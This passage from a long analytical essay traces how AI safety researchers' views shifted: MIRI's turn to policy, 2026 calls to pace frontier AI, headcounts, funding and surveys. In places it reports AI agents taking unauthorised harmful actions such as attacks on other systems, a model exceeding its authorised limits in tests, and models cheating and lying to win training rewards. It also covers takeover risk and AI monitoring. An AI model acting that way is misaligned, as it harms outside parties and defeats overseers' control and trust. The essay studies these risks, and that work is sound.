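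On these premises, it hardly matters who builds superintelligence. If an elected government, a careful company and a dictator each built one with present methods, none of them could choose its goals, so none could use it to cure cancer or rule the world. A careful builder might see the danger and refuse to run the system, but someone less careful would run a similar one a year or two later. Yudkowsky and Soares put this conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky and Soares, made the claim conditional in a shorter statement, *The Problem*. They expected human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like their current methods and understanding.

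The argument applies less well to weaker systems, such as those a leader could use for a coup, because it matters a great deal who controls them. The comparison with evolution also rests on a single case, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. Developers can try to examine AI systems and adjust their goals, which evolution couldn't do with early humans.

Yudkowsky's claim about pivotal acts depends on one project having to protect the world by itself. If governments could stop the other projects, nobody would need a powerful aligned system so soon. In 2022 he thought an agreement among powerful actors would only postpone the disaster unless both hardware and software progress stopped completely everywhere. Within a year he was calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs.

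### How MIRI came to put policy first

MIRI started a new programme of alignment research in 2017, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that it had "largely failed". In January 2024 MIRI published a new strategy, in which its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. The main aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it away from careless or malicious actors. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) adds that the halt would have to last a very long time.

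Bourgon gave two reasons. People at MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected. They had also found politicians and the public more receptive than they expected. Bourgon had attended a US Senate forum where Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, began by asking participants for their probability of doom. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but he knew of no plan with better odds. If governments would not agree to a halt, he wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to impose a halt later. By May 2024 MIRI described its objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

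MIRI had moved into politics without changing its view of the danger. In the formula, a halt would raise the chance of alignment. Bourgon wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares thought people should first enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to their smarter successors. People at MIRI turned to governance because they had lost confidence in the technical remedy for the one danger they feared, whereas Dafoe had turned to it because he saw four dangers, three of which alignment would not remove.

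In the discussion of Bourgon's post, people who disagreed about the source of the risk supported the same remedy. One commenter put the chance of doom from failed alignment at about 0.5, and the chance of doom if alignment succeeded at about 0.5. The commenter counted losing most of the future's potential value as doom. These estimates leave about a 0.25 chance of a good outcome, and eliminating either risk would raise it to about 0.5. The commenter thought the figures were more than enough to justify something like a pause.

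Replies that appear to come from MIRI staff gave much less weight to the second danger. One writer said they would be much less keen on government intervention if they did not assume that nobody will solve alignment in time. Another warned against telling governments that people might misuse superintelligence, because a government that believes criminals could control such a system will believe it could too, and may race to build one first. If AI turned out to be easy to direct at concrete tasks, this writer would want to use it to stop dangerous projects elsewhere, whereas the commenter with the two estimates of 0.5 would still have a reason to pause.

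Some readers thought MIRI was giving up too soon. One guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original lines of attack on alignment, and compared them with late nineteenth-century physicists, who searched for the ether for decades because they shared a mistaken assumption. Lisa Thiergart dissented within MIRI. She thought research was still its greater strength, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and AI companies would achieve more than a public campaign. Another commenter worried that if MIRI staked everything on alignment being hard and researchers then appeared to make progress, people might ignore its other warnings too.

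### Is alignment proving easier than feared?

By early 2026 some researchers believed they were seeing such progress. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety in December because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work and thought current methods would be enough. In January David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. His new figure assumed no further progress on alignment.

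Such a large revision changes what is worth working on. Suppose the second factor is 0.7, and treat the midpoint of each of Dalrymple's ranges for extinction as the chance of misalignment. Perfecting alignment would then raise the chance of a good outcome by about 0.32 on the old estimate, but by only 0.05 on the new one. The gain from perfecting everything else rises from 0.17 to 0.28, even though the other dangers are unchanged.

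The optimists' first argument is that developers now train AI in a way that helps it understand human values. In 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether anyone could get AI to do this. The most impressive systems then learned by trial and error in simulations. AlphaGo Zero, for example, played millions of games of Go against itself, and nothing in those games could teach it what people care about. Language models start by learning from enormous amounts of human writing, and Garriga-Alonso thinks they now understand human values fairly well as a result. Understanding people's values doesn't guarantee acting on them, but developers can use that understanding in training. Anthropic, for instance, trains its models on written principles that use words such as "helpful" and "harmless".

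The optimists also argue that developers no longer have to succeed on the first try. Garriga-Alonso thinks no new model will give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, because training one takes so much capital, models improve fairly slowly during training, and progress has been very smooth. People can therefore fail many times and learn from it. Researchers also have better tools. They deliberately try to produce misaligned behaviour in models called "model organisms" so that they can test remedies, and they use weaker AI systems to monitor stronger ones. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, said that basic methods of this kind had worked better than he expected.

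But several people who develop these methods doubt that they have reached the hard part of alignment. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said researchers were still working "on easy mode" because their models weren't really superhuman yet. Greenblatt and Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger agreed. People can often check and correct an AI's work today. Yudkowsky had argued that this stops working once a system is much better than people in some field, because if they could foresee every effect of its plans, it would not be much better than they are. Weaker AI monitors may help people check more, but nobody has tried them on a system far more capable than any human.

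Good behaviour by current models is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he expected many problems to appear only in dangerous systems. The same expectation makes his view hard to refute before it is too late to matter. The gradual pace of progress is better evidence for the optimists, because he expected sudden gains that would break many safeguards at once.

In January 2026, Dario Amodei accused the pessimists of tacitly assuming that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. One reply in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a forum discussion of his essay, was that they had argued carefully for this conclusion rather than assuming it. That fairly describes Yudkowsky's reasoning, but his argument is mostly theoretical, whereas Amodei can point to actual models, which he thinks pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text.

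Even if the alignment problem is solvable, companies may not solve it, so the size of this technical danger may depend largely on politics. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it possible to build safe AI, but said developers would need to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors, and would not do so without regulation. Greenblatt thought the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

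### Calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026, AI agents at several leading companies took harmful actions that nobody had authorised, including attacks on other organisations' computer systems. That summer and autumn, many people inside these companies called for ways to slow development.

More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 of them by its release in July. They warned that once AI automated AI research, capabilities might grow faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stressed that they wanted to be able to slow down and weren't asking for a pause. One signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good,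 but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

The letter mainly concerns the remedy. It mentions loss of control but also, more generally, "emerging risks", and the blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that it avoids spelling out the full threat. People could therefore sign it without agreeing on what they feared. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter, according to Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

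Two events in September bear more directly on the diagnosis. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, the first step in the original argument. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's decision also bears on the remedy, since a company held back a product for this reason, though only for one model.

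Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing AI progress. AI was beginning to speed up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as misaligned as those in the summer's worst incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

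He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn too little from the models of that time about the dangerous ones to come. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. People at MIRI already wanted a halt in 2023, and a much longer one. Part of this disagreement is about how well lessons from today's models will carry over to superhuman ones, which was also the main disagreement between the optimists and their critics.

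Amodei also wanted the United States and its allies to stay ahead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backed restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. If Yudkowsky's premises are right, staying ahead has little point, because a misaligned superintelligence would be just as deadly if a democracy built it. Amodei had become more worried about losing control, but he still thought it mattered who built the system. The renewed concern about misalignment in 2026 was therefore not a general return to the single-condition framing.

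His proposal also depended on governments. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei, but President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. MIRI's plan requires the US and Chinese governments to agree to much more.

Others went further than Amodei. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. In an October interview, Soares put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 50%. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026) reports that he wanted governments to stop the training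 of general-purpose systems and favoured specialised ones, such as those for cancer research. He had held both views for years.

Christiano's position had changed more. In lectures from November, published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He thought the chance of takeover would be roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. In 2023 his estimates for takeover had come to 22%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the new one assumes the fastest path. He hoped the real chance was much lower, but still called the risk exceptionally high under realistic policies.

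Christiano's evidence was mostly about training. Developers reward models for high scores, he argued, and the models increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Yudkowsky had made a similar prediction in 2022, writing that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Christiano's remedies included transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination, and he thought developers should probably slow down immediately.

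That same month, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people might lose control of AI that improved itself without limits. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* also quotes him as rejecting a "handover" of society to AI and calling for a future that gives people more agency. His concern about a handover goes beyond misalignment and is closer to gradual disempowerment. Wang mainly described the danger, although members of Congress used his warning to argue for a pause or a ban.

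In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation. He thought the right choices could make the risks of AI very small and rejected the idea that it carries a fixed probability of disaster, but he called stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his proposals would let regulators block the training or release of unsafe models. Companies would also have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Anthropic had already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

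For the time being, Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström found this hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compared the plan to driving at 85 km/h instead of 90 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of models. Six 14-day waits would then add at most 84 days, far less than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would come close, at about 12 to 18 months. The delay would be smaller if people and older models kept working during the waits.

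Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports a more basic objection from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Amodei's plan requires regulators to judge how dangerous each model is, and Westover and Sheffield argued that nobody can reliably do that yet. Companies might then continue as before with official approval.

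## Who joined the field and who paid for it

The field was much larger in 2026, when people argued over Amodei's plans, than in 2013, when it produced the race model. If the newcomers held different views from the start, the average view could have shifted without anyone changing their mind. To measure this composition effect, we would need to know how many people joined, what they worked on and what they believed. We have rough figures for the first two but very little on their beliefs.

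### Headcounts

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) put the field at about 300 full-time technical researchers and 100 non-technical ones. McAleese counted machine-learning and conceptual work on AI safety as technical, and governance, policy and research about the field itself as non-technical. He listed organisations and used staff pages, questions to employees, publications and LinkedIn to estimate how many researchers each had, counting two half-time researchers as one. His unrounded estimates were 277 technical researchers (range 99–558) and 86 non-technical ones (range 41–203). In the forum discussion *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, he estimated that there were about 600 technical and 500 non-technical researchers in 2025.

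On these figures, the non-technical share of the field rose from 25% to 45% in three years. Much of that rise probably comes from a change in what he counted. His 2022 table lists twelve non-technical organisations, while one version of his 2025 list has 45. The longer list includes campaign groups such as PauseAI and government bodies such as the European AI Office, which accounts for 50 people. It also includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which existed in 2022 but are not in the earlier table. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge has 4 people in the 2022 count and 25 in the 2025 one. Someone who works there guessed that only about a quarter of its work was relevant, which would reduce the 25 to about 6.

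Using the same list for every year is fairer. The table below totals the 2025 lists by when each organisation started, and the last row leaves out those that have closed.

| End of year | Technical | Non-technical | Non-technical share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 108 | 84 | 44% |
| 2019 | 134 | 212 | 61% |
| 2022 | 406 | 294 | 42% |
| 2025 (to September) | 624 | 489 | 44% |

These figures are calculated as if every organisation had always been its current size, so the early rows are unreliable. The lists show 40 people at GovAI from 2018, for example, though it had only about a dozen then. A reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high. But the last two rows are close together in time, and the non-technical share hardly changes between them.

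Another reader thought, from McAleese's yearly graphs, that governance was growing more slowly than technical safety, even over the previous three years. The table supports this for the whole period since 2019, though the 2019 figures are doubtful. From 2022 to 2025 it shows the opposite: non-technical work grew by 66% and technical work by 54%. Neither difference is large enough to rely on, because the staff numbers involved so much guessing.

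Both counts also leave out anyone who works on AI safety outside the listed organisations, which probably excludes many people at universities. McAleese suspected that academic work on safety had grown faster than the new organisations linked to effective altruism. The 2022 non-technical figure, however, may have been too high. One commenter thought about 55 was more accurate, which would make the share about 17%. McAleese also cites an estimate that 450 highly engaged effective altruists worked on AI safety in 2021, more than his own total for the entire field in 2022.

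### Papers at machine-learning conferences

Conference papers are easier to count than people. One count used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the largest machine-learning conferences. The model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities.

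| Year | Papers on AI safety | All accepted papers | Safety share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Most of the growth came after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and most of it came from outside the known AI safety organisations and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to one of these organisations or funders. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text did (16%). The fall is large even if the count missed some links.

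It is hard to tell from these papers what their authors fear. The largest topic was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, with 657 papers. Hundreds of others were about tricking models into misbehaving or preventing such tricks. Someone can spend a career on that because companies want reliable products, without any view on whether AI will take over the world. The count is also no guide to the balance between technical work and governance, because policy researchers mostly publish elsewhere. It includes only 26 papers on policy and governance in eight years.

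The multi-condition view is unlikely to have come mainly from a merger with AI ethics, a field concerned with present harms such as biased decisions and unaccountable companies, although newcomers from that field would have brought a longer list of problems with them. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* used keywords and then a language model to identify 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same camp, and 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two camps. Ideas can also spread without joint papers, so these figures may miss some of the influence of ethics on safety.

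### Who paid

For most of the field's history, Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Karnofsky co-founded, was by far the largest funder. It made risks from advanced AI a major priority in 2016. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of events and grants up to June 2026, puts Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety at $1.2 million in 2015, $6.6 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017, with a peak of $81.7 million in 2021. A few large grants account for much of this. A $30 million grant to OpenAI made up more than two-thirds of the 2017 total. Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley received $5.6 million in 2016, and Redwood Research received about $25 million between 2021 and 2023.

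In 2019 Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, gave $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington. This was its largest early grant for governance, so it was already paying for a lot of policy work several years before long lists of conditions became common.

According to the same dataset, governance grants came to only $0.4 million in 2018. By 2021 they had reached $3.6 million. They nearly tripled the next year, to $10.3 million, and rose again to $18.4 million in 2023. Technical safety received $24.6 million in 2023, so governance got about 43% of their combined funding. The 2018 figure makes the growth in governance funding look larger than it was. CSET's grant, spread evenly over its five years, comes to $11 million a year, more than the whole governance figure for 2022. The technical figure for 2023 also seems to be based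 on a narrower definition than Open Philanthropy's annual totals, so it doesn't show that technical funding collapsed after 2021.

Funding then came from more varied sources. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, gave roughly $32 million to AI safety in 2022 before his company went bankrupt that November. From about 2023, governments spent more than philanthropists. The dataset lists $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute and $74 million for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, out of about $764 million in itemised grants from all sources since 2014. Investors put a further $268 million into safety start-ups.

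Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is still very influential among non-profits. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that it has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. In the conference count, 120 safety papers acknowledged funding from Open Philanthropy, compared with 10 for the next most frequently acknowledged philanthropic funder.

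When the staff of a funder this large change their minds, they can change who works in the field. If they become convinced that concentrated power is a serious danger, they can pay for twenty new jobs on the subject, and a survey five years later will find twenty more people who hold that view. The new employees may never have thought otherwise, but their jobs exist because an argument persuaded the funder's staff.

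### Career advice

Career advice can have a similar effect. 80,000 Hours was already steering people towards AI policy in 2017. According to McAleese, the charity estimated in 2022 that about 300 people were working to reduce existential risk from AI, with a range of 100 to 1,500. Such a low number is a reason to join, because an extra person usually adds more when few others are working on a problem. Some of the charity's former staff also joined the field. Transformer reports that METR, a non-profit that tests the most capable AI models, has hired some of them.

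An adviser can also affect which view students start with. Students who hear about several dangers from the start can hold a multi-condition view without first having to revise the belief that misaligned AI is the one great danger. As they join the field, its average view shifts without anyone changing their mind.

### A critical study of how the ideas spread

The most detailed outside account of recruitment is by Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues, some of them at Princeton. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, did not survey opinions. They made a qualitative study of the community's "epistemic culture", meaning the shared habits and values by which a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe. They traced the origins of its main ideas in effective altruism and research on existential risk, and then examined four channels through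 which those ideas develop and spread:

- online forums and career advice, which bring people in and give them a common vocabulary
- forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive and what it will do
- research papers on AI safety, many of which circulate on the same forums
- prize competitions, which pay people to work on questions the community has chosen

They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and takes a job building language models at a technology company. She keeps reading safety papers on the forums in her spare time. Eventually she notices that the community that shaped her career is also shaping how companies, journalists and governments think about AI.

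Ahmed and colleagues argue that these channels reinforce one another and have turned several overlapping groups into a single community, whose moral convictions and factual claims are hard to separate. They think outsiders need to understand this before judging the claims. The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) quotes the issue's editors, who thought that the wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" limited what could appear in mainstream computer science publications.

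Someone posted the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, but the post drew few comments. One reader found the introduction hard to read and couldn't identify the main point, and another comment was about formatting. Nobody in the thread disputed the argument or defended the community against it.

But people inside the field have made much the same criticism. Transformer's article describes a small world in which researchers, funders and company staff often share offices, friends and homes, and warns that they may mistake groupthink for truth. According to the article, the arrangement persists partly because conferences take months to publish a paper, and someone who expects AGI within a few years doesn't want to wait for reviewers.

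The study shows how a belief could spread without much independent checking. That is a reason to give less weight to the number of people who hold the belief, but it doesn't make the belief false. This caution applies to both views in the debate, because the same forums and funders that spread Bostrom's argument in 2015 were spreading lists of grand challenges ten years later.

### Do views differ by background?

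If newcomers changed the average view, people with different backgrounds should give different answers today. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning. About 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives their average ratings.

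| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that respondents fell into two clusters, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. The first group knew less about the AI safety literature. About 63% of all respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind much of Bostrom's argument. Field suggests that scepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so their views could equally explain their familiarity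 with the literature.

The survey also tested whether reading a short text changes people's minds. Each participant read one of four, including an excerpt by Russell on alignment and a magazine article that didn't mention AGI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not enough to rule out chance. Each text took only five minutes to read, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of years of argument among colleagues.

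Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and the safety researchers mostly came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge. The researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them. More importantly, Field asked whether AI is dangerous, but not whether solving alignment would end the danger. People who fear only misaligned AI could therefore give the same answers as people who also fear other risks.

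*Big Picture AI Safety* comes closer to answering that question. It reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven of them accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. Others described more gradual or political disasters. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems that can't follow social rules would destroy people's trust in banks, courts and other institutions. Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, put the chance of a takeover at about 1% and the chance of permanent extreme inequality at about 5%.

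Hadfield's answer fits the idea that people from other disciplines bring different worries, but Belrose came from the technical side and still thought politics was the greater danger. For avoiding disaster, eight interviewees stressed technical solutions and seven stressed regulation, with some naming both. Three thought the field had wrongly neglected policy or public opinion. Eight called it too insular, which is close to what Ahmed and colleagues had found from outside the field.

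The interviewer chose people partly to get a range of opinions, so these numbers don't show how common each view was. Nobody from MIRI was available, which left out the group most likely to say that the outcome depends entirely on alignment. The 2021 survey of risk scenarios had also found wide disagreement, but it didn't show whether that disagreement was related to people's backgrounds.

None of these surveys follows the same people over time, and no known survey has asked a fixed group, several years apart, whether solving alignment would be enough for a good future. Asking a new sample every few years would not show whether people had changed their minds, because the average can also move when different people answer. A researcher would need to ask the same people the same question again and record when each entered the field.

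## New arguments, new people or a change of emphasis

Without a survey that followed the same people over time, explanations of why the average view changed have to rely on what people wrote, when they wrote it and what they later said about their own thinking. In 2019, Richard Ngo and Wei Dai discussed possible explanations in the comments on Ngo's *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*.

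Ngo had suggested that people might be keeping their conclusion while changing their reasons for it. Dai thought this was unfair to Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others who had worked on the subject from the beginning. He answered that many of the apparently new reasons were old ones that writers had stopped emphasising or had never written up clearly. For example, Ngo's list included the worry that no human can safely hold absolute power, but Dai thought coherent extrapolated volition already reflected that worry. Dai added that some people, including himself, had been interested in a singleton early on partly because they feared that competition among many powers might make a bad outcome unavoidable, and not only because they expected one machine to pull ahead.

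Ngo accepted some of this but still thought the arguments had changed over the previous decade. Researchers talked less about machines that rewrite themselves, more of them expected a slow takeoff, and they worried more about whether training would give a system the goal its developers chose. He offered three explanations, which can all be true at once:

- Newcomers joined because of the original arguments, then came to disagree with them and developed their own.
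- The founders changed their minds.
- Readers had misunderstood the founders, or the founders had stressed some of their beliefs too much, so only the emphasis changed.

Ngo, who described himself as a newcomer with a limited view of the field's history, said he would be surprised if any one of these explanations accounted for most of the change. Dai agreed that the changes were real and went beyond emphasis. Another commenter thought emphasis explained most of it. This commenter argued that as narrow AI systems improved, it became easier to imagine people building every part of a dangerous system themselves, and that if taking over the world requires five abilities instead of five hundred, nobody needs to assume that the machine will develop most of them on its own.

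The changes on Ngo's list all concern how AI might become misaligned or how fast it might improve, not how dictators or terrorists might use AI that obeys them. His three explanations apply just as well to the move towards seeing alignment as one condition among many, but their relative importance could be different.

A reply to Adamczewski's essay on the shift in arguments suggested a fourth explanation. Some people in 2010 surely already thought the main danger from AI was that bad people would use it, and perhaps the community's boundary later moved to include them. Suppose 20 of the 100 people in a community hold the multi-condition view, as do 270 of the 300 people outside it who work on related problems. If everyone starts to treat the two groups as one field, the share holding that view rises from 20% to 72.5% without any new researchers or changes of opinion.

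There is some evidence for this. Dafoe studied the causes of war before he worked on AI. McAleese's 2025 headcount includes institutes that existed in 2022 but that he hadn't counted then, so the boundary of the field did move in his lists. But it hasn't expanded to include everyone. Researchers in AI ethics, who had been writing about corporate power and biased systems for years, still mostly publish with one another.

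### How old the concerns are

If people changed their minds because they encountered new ideas, each concern should have spread soon after someone first stated it. For each of five concerns, the table gives the earliest statement found and the date when several people or an organisation began to treat it as a main topic. Where a concern entered the governance agenda years before it had a detailed literature, the table gives both dates.

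| Concern | Earliest statement found | Wide uptake | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Races between developers | 2001: Yudkowsky considers competing projects and thinks the problem minor | 2017–18: AI governance becomes a field | About 16 years |
| Misuse | 2004: readers ask Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda built an AI | 2018: report on malicious use | 14 years |
| Concentrated power | 2011: Shulman and Armstrong warn of permanent totalitarianism | 2018: Dafoe's agenda; 2025: work on AI-enabled coups | 7 or 14 years |
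| Gradual loss of influence | 2014: Bostrom's chapter on multipolar outcomes | 2018: Dafoe's agenda, as value erosion; 2025: work on gradual disempowerment | 4 or 11 years |
| Digital minds | 2014: the same chapter, on digital workers that may lack joy or consciousness | 2024–25: lists by Finnveden and by MacAskill and Moorhouse | About 10 years |

Earlier statements may well exist, and finding them would only lengthen the gaps. The uptake dates are less certain because they depend on whom one counts. The table lists misuse as a main topic from 2018, but nearly seven years later the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024) still described discussion of existential risk from AI as largely focused on alignment. A later uptake date for misuse would lengthen that gap too.

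The objection that sudden jumps are unlikely, which Hanson made in 2008, also took until around 2018 to become influential within the field. People who later wrote lists of conditions didn't always claim to have found anything new. *Alignment is not all you need*, a forum post whose list begins with the difficulty of coordinating developers, presents its concerns as familiar ones that its author hadn't seen collected in a short form.

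The long gaps therefore suggest that new arguments were not the main cause, but first mentions are a poor measure of when an argument became available. Yudkowsky raised the problem of races in 2001 mainly to explain why it wasn't serious, and the passage didn't explain why it might be. The race model of 2013 gave a reason, and a research field followed about four years later. Shulman and Bostrom published their detailed work on digital minds in 2021, three years before Finnveden's list. The gaps are much shorter when measured from the first detailed argument.

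That comparison favours new arguments, but it is partly circular because the 2025 papers on coups and disempowerment are the detailed arguments for those concerns, and the table also counts them as evidence of wide uptake. Writing them also took time and money. When Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*, few people could have spent a year working out how a head of state might use AI to replace soldiers.

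A change of emphasis can also happen inside a single argument. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) deals mostly with what he calls the "classic issues", and he still fears misaligned machines. But he puts less weight than some earlier writers on very rapid progress, self-improving AI and one actor dominating the world, premises that had made other dangers look unimportant. A reader can accept his whole argument and still have no reason to think that one aligned machine would take care of those dangers.

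### Four people's own accounts

Bostrom, Karnofsky, Christiano and MacAskill have all written or spoken about AI risk over many years, so their records should show whether they moved from one view to the other.

Karnofsky gave the most detailed account. His *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) summarises a longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, in which he traces his opinion of AI risk back to 2007. That year, people who later joined the effective altruism movement introduced him to Yudkowsky's ideas. He could follow the basic logic and thought the subject deserved more attention, but hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's work. He took this to mean that experts had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to state them.

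By 2012 he had a guess at the best counterargument. MIRI seemed to assume that advanced AI would be an agent, which pursues goals by itself, when it might be a tool, which only gives people information. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning, he began to suspect that their colleagues had no counterarguments and were uninterested, or afraid of looking unserious.

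The publication of *Superintelligence* changed Karnofsky's mind more than anything else. He had skimmed the book before its release, found its message very similar to what MIRI had been saying for years, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention. Stuart Russell agreed that there was a value alignment problem, Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. A conference in early 2015 settled the matter for him. He had known the argument for about seven years, and he finally changed his mind largely because of how other people reacted to it.

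He had other reasons too. Progress in deep learning made him doubt that people would be able to see how such systems worked, and progress in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools. He also came to think more highly of effective altruists, and resolved to give more weight to arguments that got significant attention from the relevant people among them. When the head of a large funder adopts that rule, changes in the community's membership can affect which projects get money.

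Holden Karnofsky's large change of mind was towards concern about alignment, the opposite of the field's overall shift. His 2023 list on Cold Takes added other issues but kept misaligned AI at the top, and he feared that people generally overrated the danger of power imbalances relative to misalignment.

MacAskill also came to AI from a sceptical position. He attended Bostrom's seminars for *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013 and found them frustrating, as he told Rob Wiblin in an interview with 80,000 Hours in early 2025. He thought the work was too speculative to have much effect, and he now says events proved him wrong. Later he argued that people should be slow to believe they live at an unusually important moment in history, because so few moments can be. He gave up much of this scepticism after people who reasoned in detail about particular trends made better predictions about the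 coronavirus, solar power and AI.

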